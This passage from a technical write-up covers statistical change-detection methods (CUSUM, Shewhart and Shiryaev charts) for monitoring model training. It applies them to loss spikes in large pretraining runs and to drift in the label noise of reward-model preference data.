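Both figures agree with exact calculations. Lucas and Saccucci give an average run length of 465 for the two-sided version of this chart, and they give a delay of 10.4. The two-sided version combines two one-sided charts that raise false alarms equally often, so each must have a γ of about 930, which is within 1% of the formula's value.

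Chen and colleagues tested the formula on sets of 10,000 simulated runs and concluded that it is off by 2% at most, but their results support that only for shifts up to about one standard deviation. At 3.5 standard deviations, the simulated delay was 1.73 observations and the formula gave 1.50, which is 13% too short but only about a quarter of an observation off. Bourazas recommends the formula for k up to about 1, which covers the small shifts that a CUSUM is meant for.

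### The risk of a false alarm in one run

An average run length of 938 is an average over many runs, whereas a developer usually wants to know the chance of any false alarm before the current run ends. In healthy data a CUSUM keeps returning to zero, and each return erases its history. The chance of a false alarm is therefore nearly the same at every step, about 1/γ, which makes the waiting time roughly exponential. Over m steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about

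1 − e^(−m/γ).

Simulations by Chen and colleagues support this. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean. In one set of 10,000 healthy runs, the time to a false alarm had a mean of 499 observations and a standard deviation of 487.

In a fitting run of 3,000 steps that logs the loss at every step, γ = 938 gives a false alarm probability of 1 − e^−3.2, or about 96%, so the textbook design would interrupt nearly every healthy run. Reducing the risk to 5% requires γ to be about 20 times the length of the run, or 60,000. Siegmund's formula then gives a threshold of 9.1 and a detection delay of just under 19 steps.

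| Risk of a false alarm in 3,000 steps | γ | Threshold h (k = 0.5) | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 938 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 4,300 | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 10.8 | 21.8 |

Lowering the risk of a false alarm from near certainty to 5% adds about eight steps of delay, and lowering it further to 1% adds about three more. Even the longest of these delays is less than 1% of the run. The right risk depends on the harm from a false alarm compared with the computation wasted by a late one, but for a shift of this size the developer has little reason to accept a high risk of false alarms.

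Watching for decreases as well as increases requires a second one-sided chart, which adds its own false alarms. The combined false-alarm rate is the sum of the two charts' rates (Bourazas), so each chart needs a γ of 120,000 to keep the total risk at 5%. This raises the threshold to about 9.8 and the delay to 20 steps.

### Early false alarms

Critics object that the average run length does not show how soon a false alarm may come. If the waiting time is exponential with mean γ, half of all healthy runs have a false alarm before step 0.69γ. At γ = 938, half have one by step 650, and one in ten has one within the first 99 steps.

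For other rules, the average can be much more misleading. A rule could toss a coin at the start, raise an alarm immediately on heads, and otherwise wait 2γ steps before raising one. Its average run length would be about γ, but half of all healthy runs would get a false alarm at the first step.

The CUSUM's head start has a milder version of this problem. It lowered the average run length only from 465 to 430, but nearly all of that loss comes from runs in which a sum reaches the threshold before it first returns to zero. A drop of that size means that roughly one healthy run in twelve raises a false alarm this early. The developer might still accept the risk after a repair that may not have worked, when a failure is more likely than usual.

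Tartakovsky and colleagues describe an alternative that the statistician Tze Leung Lai proposed in 1998. It limits the false-alarm probability in every window of m steps to α, wherever the window begins. For a chart that looks back at most m observations, a threshold of log(2m/α) nats guarantees this. With m = 3,000 and α = 5%, the threshold is 11.7. The delay for a shift of one standard deviation is then about 24 steps instead of 19, but the bound doesn't rely on Siegmund's approximation or on an exponential waiting time.

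### Shewhart's limit at the same false-alarm rate

A Shewhart chart's γ is one divided by the probability that a healthy value crosses the limit. For γ = 60,000 and normal data, a one-sided limit must be 4.15 standard deviations above the mean. The comparison below uses the same CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 9.1) for every shift size.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM delay | Shewhart delay |
|---|---|---|
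| 0.5 | 106 | 7,600 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 19 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 7 | 63 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The Shewhart chart takes about 1,200 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which is a large part of the run. At γ = 500, its two-sided version took about 55 observations to detect the same shift. Raising γ 120-fold to tighten the false-alarm requirement made the chart more than 20 times slower, but only about doubled the CUSUM's delay.

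The Shewhart chart becomes faster than the CUSUM once the shift is a little over 3.5 standard deviations. For a shift of 5, the Shewhart chart usually signals on the first changed value, whereas the CUSUM needs two or three, because one value adds only about 4.5 to a sum that has to reach 9.1. Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is itself a CUSUM, with a threshold of zero and the allowance k set to the Shewhart limit. By Moustakides's theorem, a CUSUM is optimal for a shift of 2k, so a Shewhart chart is optimal for a shift of twice its limit. The usual limit of 3 is best for a shift of 6 standard deviations, and a limit of 4.15 is best for a shift of 8.3.

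A CUSUM tuned to exactly 0.75 standard errors would detect the label-noise drift after 31 logged values instead of 33, so the tuning matters much less than accumulating evidence.

### Errors in the baseline

The exponential relation that makes false alarms much rarer for a small added delay also makes γ sensitive to errors in the estimated healthy mean. If the estimate is slightly too low, healthy values look slightly high, and the sum drifts down more slowly than it should. Substituting the error for δ in Siegmund's formula gives the size of the effect.

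Suppose a developer sets k = 0.5 and h = 9.1 for a γ of 60,000, but the estimated mean is 0.1 standard deviations too low. The true γ is then about 12,000, and the risk of a false alarm over 3,000 steps is 22% instead of 5%. If the estimate is 0.2 standard deviations too low, a typical error for a baseline estimated from 25 values, γ falls to about 2,700 and the risk rises to 68%. If the estimate is 0.2 too high, there are almost no false alarms, but the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation increases from 19 steps to 29.

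More data help slowly because the error in the baseline shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A baseline from 400 independent values has a typical error of 0.05, and if the estimate is low by that much, the false alarm risk is about 11%. Calculating h to three decimal places from a short control run is therefore of little use, because the error in the baseline matters more. It would be better to collect more healthy data, or to raise the threshold by another unit or two, which adds two steps of delay per unit.

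### Shiryaev's Bayesian alternative

The probability that a particular alarm is real depends on how common failures are, so neither γ nor the risk per run gives it. Suppose one run in ten fails, the chart detects every failure, and 5% of healthy runs produce a false alarm. Then 1,000 runs would produce 100 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 31% of the alarms would be false.

Shiryaev's formulation assumes a fixed probability ρ of a change at each step, which gives the change point ν a geometric prior distribution. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky state the problem as choosing an alarm time T that minimises the average delay after a true change, E[T − ν + 1 | T ≥ ν], while keeping the probability of a false alarm, P(T < ν), at or below α. Both the delay and the false alarm probability are averaged over the random change point as well as the data.

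Shiryaev proved that his rule, which raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a change crosses a fixed level, is the best one for this problem. Setting the level at 1 − α always keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, because the chance that an alarm is false is one minus the posterior probability at that moment. This level is slightly stricter than necessary, since the posterior probability usually jumps past it.

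The calculation is almost the same as for the Shiryaev-Roberts chart. With L_t for the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, the statistic and the probability are

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·L_t / (1 − ρ), and P(change has happened) = R_t / (R_t + 1/ρ).

In the example of twelve losses, the Shiryaev-Roberts chart raised its alarm when its statistic reached 553. The alarm was correct, but if one in ten 3,000-step runs fails, 1/ρ is about 28,500, and the probability that a change had happened by then was only 553/(553 + 28,500), or 2%. If failures were much more frequent, at one per 100 steps, the same data would give a probability of about 85%.

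For the probability to reach 95%, R has to reach 19/ρ. This threshold is about 540,000 if one run in ten fails, and 57,000 if ρ is 1/3,000, which would mean that 63% of runs fail. The higher threshold is 9.5 times the lower one, but it adds only about 4.5 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. A rough guess at ρ therefore has little effect on the speed of detection, but if the guess is wrong by a large factor, the stated probability can be too.

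The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that it requires a prior. A team can estimate ρ from records of many similar runs, but a team training its first reward model has no such records. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, studied rules for when the prior is not completely known. The minimax criteria of Lorden and Pollak avoid the problem by assuming nothing about when the change happens. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, argues that the various criteria differ mainly in how they treat the change time, and puts them into one framework by modelling that time as random.

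A geometric prior also makes failure equally likely at every step, whereas label noise is more likely to rise when a new group of annotators starts work or the instructions change. The probability calculation can use a larger ρ at those steps. Shiryaev's proof of exact optimality would then no longer apply, but Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that his rule remains asymptotically optimal, as α goes to zero, for a very broad class of priors.

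## Detecting loss spikes

A large loss spike is easy to notice, since a jump of 12 standard errors crosses even a strict Shewhart limit in a single step. Deciding which spikes matter is harder, because a long run can have hundreds and recover from most of them without intervention. The best measurements come from studies of pretraining, which means training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. None of these studies covered reward model training, so their spike rates may not apply to it.

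### Why the loss spikes

Developers train most large models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient g²,

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²,

and divides the weight's step by √v. After a stretch of small gradients, v is small and the optimizer takes large steps for the gradients it receives. If the gradients then grow, v should grow too and shorten the steps, but at β₂ = 0.999 an old value takes about 690 steps to lose half its weight. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced spikes to this lag. In a one-variable test problem with β₂ = 0.99, the steps became unstably large at step 782, but v kept shrinking until step 845, and the loss spiked in between. Lowering β₂ also made spikes less frequent in a language model with 187 million parameters.

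A shorter lag does not eliminate spikes. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the six language models of *K2-Horizon* (2026) with β₂ = 0.95, which halves an old value's weight in 14 steps, and all six still had spikes. The learning rate, which scales all steps, may be part of the reason. Five of the models kept it at its peak throughout pretraining, and 43% to 67% of their spike episodes came in the first 40% of the run. The smallest model's learning rate declined, and 91% of its spike episodes came in the first 40%. The learning rate also declined in the team's earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), and most of its spikes came early. The team suggests that a constant high rate lets spikes continue late into training, but the models also differed in size and data.

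Rounding errors can cause a slower failure. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that look healthy for most of training and then diverge permanently. In the paper's small models, the scores for all possible next tokens drifted away from zero together. This is harmless in exact arithmetic because only differences between scores matter, but a large 16-bit number has few digits left for small differences. Runs that used 32-bit numbers in the output layer stayed stable.

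A reward model's loss also depends only on score differences, so it could have the same weakness. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If a reward model computed its scores in that format and their average drifted to 100, scores near the average could not differ by less than 0.5 unless they were equal. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a reported failure, but it is a reason to log the average score even though the average makes a poor alarm.

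### Narrow and wide spikes

*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which last longer and can reduce benchmark results to nearly random levels. *K2-V2* accordingly used rollbacks only for wide spikes. A rollback resumes training from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, had spikes of both kinds. In one, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. In another, which began at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still elevated when that branch of training ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the second pass over the same steps had no spike.

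A spike's width is a useful guide to how much harm it does, but it can't be measured when the spike begins. Bai and colleagues sort spikes into four types by their consequences, from neutral to catastrophic, and say that distinguishing the types precisely is still an open problem.

### What K2-Horizon counted

To count spikes on a common scale, *K2-Horizon* uses a score that *K2-V2* introduced. Let y_t be the loss at step t and m_t the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. MAD_t is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the losses in that window from their own rolling medians. The score is

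z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normal. A few extreme values hardly move a median, so a brief spike does not raise the baseline it is measured against. An episode begins when z_t exceeds 5 and ends once z_t has stayed below 2 for three steps.

The table separates episodes in the final model's history from those on erased branches, which the team discarded by returning to a checkpoint. A rollback means a return of more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

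| Model | Steps | Episodes in final history | Steps per episode | Episodes on erased branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 9,200 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 4,900 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 2,700 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 37,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 2,500 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 3,400 | 38 | 11 |

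The spikes in the largest model were short but severe. In phase 1, half of the episodes lasted four steps or fewer, but the median episode peaked at a score of about 17 and the highest at about 950.

### The score as a control chart

Raising an alarm whenever z_t exceeds 5 is a Shewhart chart with a moving baseline. If the noise were independent and normal, a healthy run would cross the limit about once in 3.5 million steps, or 0.3 times in 1.1 million. The five smaller models had 30 to 403 episodes in runs of 0.6 to 1.1 million steps, roughly 100 to 1,300 times as many as this calculation predicts.

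These counts do not measure how many failures occurred. Independent noise from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal curve but has heavier tails, would cross the limit about 225 times in 1.1 million steps with nothing wrong. The 3.7B model had 225 episodes and one rollback, while the 32B model had 100 episodes and 13 rollbacks. The training data alone do not explain the counts either, because the 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches at every step, yet one had more than seven times as many episodes as the other.

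Peak scores are more useful for distinguishing real instabilities from noise. With the same t-distributed noise, fewer than one alarm in 10,000 would reach a score of 17, but half of the largest model's episodes in phase 1 did. Most of those were therefore probably real instabilities, although the single-step example shows that a real instability can be harmless. In mid-training, a later stage on more carefully chosen data, the largest model had 12 episodes in 57,000 steps. Ten of them peaked between 5.0 and 5.8, about what heavy-tailed noise would produce.

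### Waiting for several high values

A simple way to ignore isolated outliers is to require m high values in a row. If each healthy value independently exceeds the limit with probability p, the average run length is

(p^−m − 1) / (1 − p).

For the t-distributed noise and a limit of 5, the probability p that noise alone pushes a value over the limit is about 1 in 4,900. Requiring two consecutive high values raises the average run length to 24 million steps and reduces the expected false alarms in 1.1 million steps from 225 to 0.05, but it delays detection by one step.

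Requiring five high losses in a row helps less in real training, because high losses come in clusters. The rule would exclude at least half of the phase 1 episodes in the largest model, since half lasted four steps or fewer, but many of the others could still trigger it. It would also miss any failure shorter than five steps, however severe.

A rule that requires more values to exceed its limit can use a lower limit. The rules below all have an average run length of 60,000 for independent normal noise. The detection delays assume a lasting rise in the loss.

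| Rule | Limit, in standard deviations | Delay for a rise of 1 | Delay for a rise of 3 | Delay for a rise of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high value | 4.15 | 1,200 | 8 | 1 |
| Three in a row | 1.95 | 240 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten in a row | 0.39 | 84 | 10 | 10 |

Requiring three losses in a row above the threshold works well for moderate jumps and delays detection of a large one by only two steps. For small lasting shifts, a CUSUM works much better than any of these rules.

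Bai and colleagues reached a similar rule differently, by predicting spikes from the curvature of the loss in the direction of the gradient. The optimizer becomes unstable when this curvature is too high. Noise from random batches made single readings unreliable, so they took the smallest of three consecutive readings. In a small language model, this measure exceeded the stability threshold at all seven spikes. The third reading comes from the following step, so the result is available one step late.

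### Changes that end by themselves

Average detection delay is a natural measure for a lasting change, but a loss spike may end before the alarm. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023) distinguish temporary changes worth detecting even after they end, such as water contamination, from threats for which an alarm after a deadline is useless. For the second group, they propose maximising the probability of detection within a set time.

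They also replace the average run length with a window criterion like Lai's, which limits the probability of a false alarm in the next m steps to at most α, given that none has occurred so far. This guarantees an average run length of at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α, or 57,001 steps for m = 3,000 and α = 5%.

The maximum likelihood approach leads to a CUSUM, a CUSUM with a limited window, or a finite moving average, depending on how much is known about the spike's duration. A finite moving average adds up the evidence from a fixed number of recent values. Suppose the loss rises by three standard deviations for four steps. A limit of 4.15 standard deviations on single values has a 41% chance of detecting the spike. The same limit on the standardized sum of the latest four values has a 97% chance of detecting it by the fourth step, and causes no more false alarms.

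A wide loss spike that damages the weights is worth detecting even after the loss recovers, because later training builds on the damaged model. But if the response is to skip the harmful update, the alarm has to come before the optimizer applies it.

### The live monitor

*K2-Horizon* used its score to count spikes and a separate monitor to track the loss during training. Every 30 minutes, the monitor read the loss at each step over the previous 35 minutes. It restarted training from a checkpoint if all losses in a window of ten consecutive steps exceeded 0.97 and the largest exceeded 1.2. A looser test, with windows of five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, triggered only a notification. *K2-V2* had used the same design, with one threshold to test whether a rise persists and another to test whether it is severe.

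In the single-step example, one unit of the score was about 0.012 in loss. On that scale, the restart test required ten losses nearly 7 units above the baseline, including one about 26 units above it. Ordinary noise should almost never trigger such a test. But the thresholds are absolute losses, and the team warns that they need retuning if the loss range shifts. In phase 2, on new data, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and 0.98 over the last 1,000. A threshold of 0.97 would have been below the normal loss, so the persistence test would not have filtered out brief spikes.

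Reading the log every 30 minutes delays detection of a spike that begins at a random time by an average of 15 minutes, and by up to 30. Changing the detection threshold can't reduce this delay. If each reward model training step takes two seconds, 30 minutes is 900 steps, or nearly a third of a 3,000-step run. At that interval, it makes little difference whether a rule needs three steps or ten to detect a spike. Reading the loss at every step removes the delay and takes almost no computation.

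The team usually responded to a spike in the largest model by resuming from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it rolled back further, by up to 4,217 steps, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike episode.

Resuming from the latest checkpoint sometimes failed repeatedly. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Training got past that point after a rollback to step 196,000, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. It then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and passed that stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately gave the monitor no guard against such loops, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

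The same batches were harmless after a deeper rollback, so the cause was probably a combination of the data and the state of the model and optimizer. In their work on precision, Chen and colleagues similarly found that skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only postponed the next ones. The replays also inflate the spike counts. Each repeat on an erased branch counts as a new episode, so the 184 erased episodes in phase 1 represent fewer than 184 separate problems.

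### Gradient norms as a warning

A gradient must be large before it can damage the weights, so the K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm gives early warning of loss spikes. The team modelled the probability that a spike begins at each step, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. In the largest model, when the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Increases 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable effect. The team adds that the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

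Even in those ten steps, the gradient norm is weak evidence. Phase 1 had one episode per 2,500 steps in its final history. A rise of three standard deviations in the gradient norm increases the odds of a spike at the next step about sevenfold, but the chance is still only about 1 in 370.

Gradients of individual weights can be far more extreme. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined the first 1,000 training steps of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found frequent small bumps in the loss that coincided with gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size. They identified these spikes by dividing each gradient by its average over the whole period, including later steps. A live monitor has no access to later steps, so their optimizer compares the squared gradient with Adam's running average v.

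*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen et al., 2025) applies an adaptive z-score to the overall gradient norm and uses it to correct the gradient instead of raising an alarm. After a 25-step warm-up, the method tracks the norm's mean μ and standard deviation σ with an exponentially weighted average, in which the latest 23 steps have half the weight. If the norm is z standard deviations above the mean and z exceeds 2.5, the method reduces the norm to μ + (2.5²/z)σ. For example, it would reduce a norm 10 standard deviations above the mean to 0.625 standard deviations above it. The method then updates μ and σ with the reduced norm, because the original norm would inflate later limits and skipping the step would bias them downward.

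Normal noise crosses a limit of 2.5 about once in 160 steps, which would mean about 19 false alarms in a 3,000-step run. That is too many for an engineer to investigate but acceptable when each one only shrinks one gradient. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Kumar and colleagues counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, six with a fixed limit and none with their method. At five times that learning rate, the gradient norm stayed high and the run diverged despite continuous clipping.

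The check of the normality assumption gives it limited support. A test rejected normality for steps 500 to 635 and narrowly failed to reject it for steps 3,050 to 3,185. Samples of about 135 values can support a limit of 2.5, but they provide almost no evidence about events expected once in 60,000 steps.

### Failures without a spike

A model can get worse while its loss looks normal. *K2-Horizon* reports that during mid-training of the 3.7B model, scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no corresponding loss spike. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated and ended up higher than before. The largest model also had brief drops on two other benchmarks without a noticeable change in loss.

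The published loss curve for the 3.7B model has points only at the evaluated checkpoints, so it could miss a brief spike between them. The drop may also have been partly an artefact of scoring. *K2-V2* attributes unstable GSM8K scores partly to changes in answer format that the grading software misread. Either way, monitoring the loss would not have revealed the problem.

A reward model could fail unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose it gets worse at judging medical answers, which make up 3% of its pairs, and the loss on those pairs rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The average loss rises by only 0.012, far less than the noise in a typical logged value. Regular tests on held-out pairs from each subject would detect the problem much sooner.

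### Shorter runs and noisier batches

Reward model runs are far shorter than pretraining runs, which leaves little data for a baseline. K2-Horizon's 1% window contains 11,000 losses in a run of 1.1 million steps, but only 30 in a run of 3,000 steps. For normally distributed data, a standard deviation estimated from the MAD of 30 values has a typical error of about 20%. If the estimate is 20% too low, a nominal limit of 5 is effectively a limit of 4, and false alarms become about 110 times as frequent. A longer window would reduce this error, but it would include more of the early period when the loss falls quickly.

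Earlier control runs can supply more data, but rarely enough to measure the extreme tail. An average run length of 60,000 steps means one false alarm per 20 healthy runs of 3,000 steps. A team with two or three control runs cannot check that rate directly, so it has to assume a shape for the tail. The pretraining counts suggest that a normal tail is a poor assumption.

The batches are also much noisier. K2-Horizon's models averaged the loss over 8 to 34 million tokens per step, so one odd document hardly mattered. A preference pair provides only one label, and a reward model may train on only eight pairs per step on each device. If the model scores the wrong answer 10 points higher in one pair, the loss on that pair is about 10. If the other seven pairs average 0.5, the batch loss is 1.7. With the standard deviation of 0.6 per pair assumed earlier, this is 5.6 standard errors above normal.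 One wrong label can therefore trigger an alarm with a limit of 5 even when training is healthy. In a batch of 64 pairs, it would raise the loss by only 2 standard errors.

Requiring two high batches in a row would remove most of these false alarms. If one batch in 500 contains such a pair, a limit on single batches raises about six false alarms in 3,000 steps, while the two-in-a-row rule raises about 0.01. A monitor could also log the median loss of the pairs in each batch. A single wrong label barely moves the median, but an unstable update that damages the whole network should raise it by increasing the loss on many pairs.

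## Detecting drift in label noise

Label-noise drift is too small to notice in any single batch, unlike a loss spike. But a team can often detect it before training starts, because it shows up in the labels.

### How many preference labels are wrong

Estimates of the label error rate vary widely with the dataset and the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable label errors, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and counted the labels the model contradicted, which gave 25%, compared with 39% from Cleanlab.

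Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure than error. Human annotators agreed about 80% of the time on the legal preference pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) and on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025). For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

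If every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently at rate ε, two of them would agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 80% would then mean an error rate of 11%, and 71.4% would mean 17%. Either assumption can fail. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences, and counting the second kind as error overstates ε. When annotators share the same mistakes, they agree more often and the formula understates ε. The AI labelers in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could reflect either accuracy or a common bias.

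### Why the error rate changes

Fatigue is one cause of drift in label noise. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and passed only six of ten attention checks. Two others drifted more gradually and still passed the checks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of them had the most long runs.

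If annotators tire at different times, the average error rate of a large pool may hardly change. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction at once. There is little direct evidence for this hypothesis from preference labelling. If it is correct, adding more annotators who work under the same conditions would not dilute the shift.

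Replacing an AI labeler can change the labels suddenly. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher. The rise was not perfectly uniform, since 37% of the top-ranked proposals changed. A uniform rise would not affect preference labels, because it would leave every comparison the same. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, so 86% of pairs tied. If a team labelled pairs from those scores and broke ties at random, the ties alone would make about 43% of the labels wrong.

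An AI labeler can also become less accurate without being changed. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as what happens when a fixed judge agrees less with human evaluation because the cases it receives have changed. Other causes of drift in label noise include new annotators, revised instructions and poisoning, in which someone flips labels on chosen topics.

### Shuffling removes the change point

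Training code normally shuffles the data. Suppose a team collects 100,000 labels and the error rate rises from 20% to 30% halfway through. After shuffling, every batch has an expected error rate of 25%, so the loss is too high throughout training but has no change point. A better statistic or threshold cannot help, because shuffling erases the order in which the labels arrived.

The chart therefore has to follow the order of collection. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably include annotator identities. With timestamps, a team can sort the labels and run the chart before training. It can also run the chart during collection, while it can still correct the instructions. If the team retrains the reward model repeatedly, the successive batches of new labels also preserve some of the order.

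Experiments with a constant noise rate don't show whether a method can detect drift. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swapped the two answers in each pair independently with a fixed probability between 0 and 30%, so the data had no change point.

### Agreement with a frozen reference

Since nobody knows the correct label for most pairs, the monitor needs a substitute. One option is a reference model with frozen weights, such as last month's reward model. Suppose it picks the correct answer with probability q, and annotators flip a share ε of labels regardless of whether the reference is right. A recorded label matches the reference if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

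a = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = q − (2q − 1)ε.

At q = 0.85, a rise in ε from 20% to 30% lowers agreement from 71% to 64%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula of the same form in *How Humans Help LLMs* for checking an annotator against an expert. They write the agreement rate as (1 + c̄η)/2, where η is the share of items the annotator treats carefully and c̄ measures how closely the annotator's preferences match the expert's. An annotator who guesses on the remaining items gets half of them wrong, so ε = (1 − η)/2. With c̄ = 2q − 1, the two formulas are identical.

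The agreement rate between a reference model and the labels is not enough to determine the label error rate. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four preference datasets. Agreement of 71% could come from a reference that is 85% accurate and labels that are 20% wrong, a perfect reference and labels that are 29% wrong, or a reference that is 71% accurate and perfect labels. But if the reference's accuracy stays constant, a fall in agreement has to come from the labels.

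The reward model in training is a poor reference because its q rises as it learns. If q rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while ε rises from 20% to 30%, agreement goes up from 62% to 64%, and the improvement in the model hides the deterioration in the labels. The model also learns the annotators' systematic errors and then agrees with the wrong labels they produce.

Even with a frozen reference, the formula can overstate how much agreement falls when label noise rises. Pan and colleagues argue that noise in preference data typically depends on the pair, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The reference is likely to be less accurate on the same pairs. If it is 60% accurate on the pairs where the extra errors occur, each flip lowers expected agreement by 0.2 instead of 0.7, and a 10-point rise in ε lowers agreement by only two points.

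### A CUSUM for agreement

Agreement is a yes-or-no outcome, so the CUSUM can use the likelihood ratio for a Bernoulli variable, as it did earlier for pair accuracy. If it is set to detect a fall in the agreement rate from 0.71 to 0.64, each label that matches the reference adds log(0.64/0.71) = −0.104 to the sum, and each mismatch adds log(0.36/0.29) = 0.216.

After the change, the information rate is

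0.64 × (−0.104) + 0.36 × 0.216 ≈ 0.0114 nats per label.

For an average run length of one million labels, the threshold log γ is 13.8 nats, and log γ / I gives a delay of about 1,200 labels. This is cautious, since a threshold set for exactly one false alarm per million labels would be about 9 nats, with a delay of roughly 730 labels.

A rise in ε that lowers agreement by two points, to 69%, provides 0.00096 nats per label. A chart tuned to this change would need about 14,000 labels to detect it. The chart above would detect it only by chance, because its sum drifts upward only when agreement is below 67.6%.

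If only one annotator deteriorates, a separate chart for each annotator detects the change much faster than a pooled chart. Suppose one of 20 equally active annotators starts guessing, so that their error rate rises from 20% to 50%. The pool's error rate rises by only 1.5 points, and a pooled chart tuned to this change would need about 52,000 labels to detect it. With the same overall false-alarm rate, a chart for that annotator alone would need about 140 of their own labels, or 2,800 from the whole pool. To run separate charts, a team needs to know which annotator produced each label.

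### Hidden items with known answers

Changes in the prompts can cause false alarms on the frozen-reference chart. Harder prompts lower q, and a fall in q from 0.85 to 0.73 has exactly the same effect on agreement as the rise in label noise. Even a fall to 0.80 would cut the average run length from more than a million labels to about 17,000. This is a serious problem in repeated retraining, because each wave contains answers from a new policy.

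Known-answer items avoid the problem. The team hides pairs with trusted labels among the ordinary ones and monitors how often annotators get them right. A rise in ε from 20% to 30% lowers that rate from 80% to 70%, and each item then provides 0.028 nats of evidence, about two and a half times as much as a comparison with the reference. But known-answer items take annotators' time without adding training data, so they might make up only 2% of the stream.

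As another check, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If careful annotators repeat their own label 95% of the time, the same rise in noise lowers self-agreement from 77% to 68%. The table compares the three signals at one false alarm per million labels, using log γ / I.

| Signal | Healthy rate | Rate after the change | Nats per item | Items to detect | Labels to detect |
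|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference, every label | 71% | 64% | 0.0114 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Known answers, 2% of labels | 80% | 70% | 0.0282 | 350 | 17,600 |
| Known answers, 10% of labels | 80% | 70% | 0.0282 | 410 | 4,100 |
| Repeated pairs, 2% of labels | 77% | 68% | 0.0212 | 470 | 23,400 |

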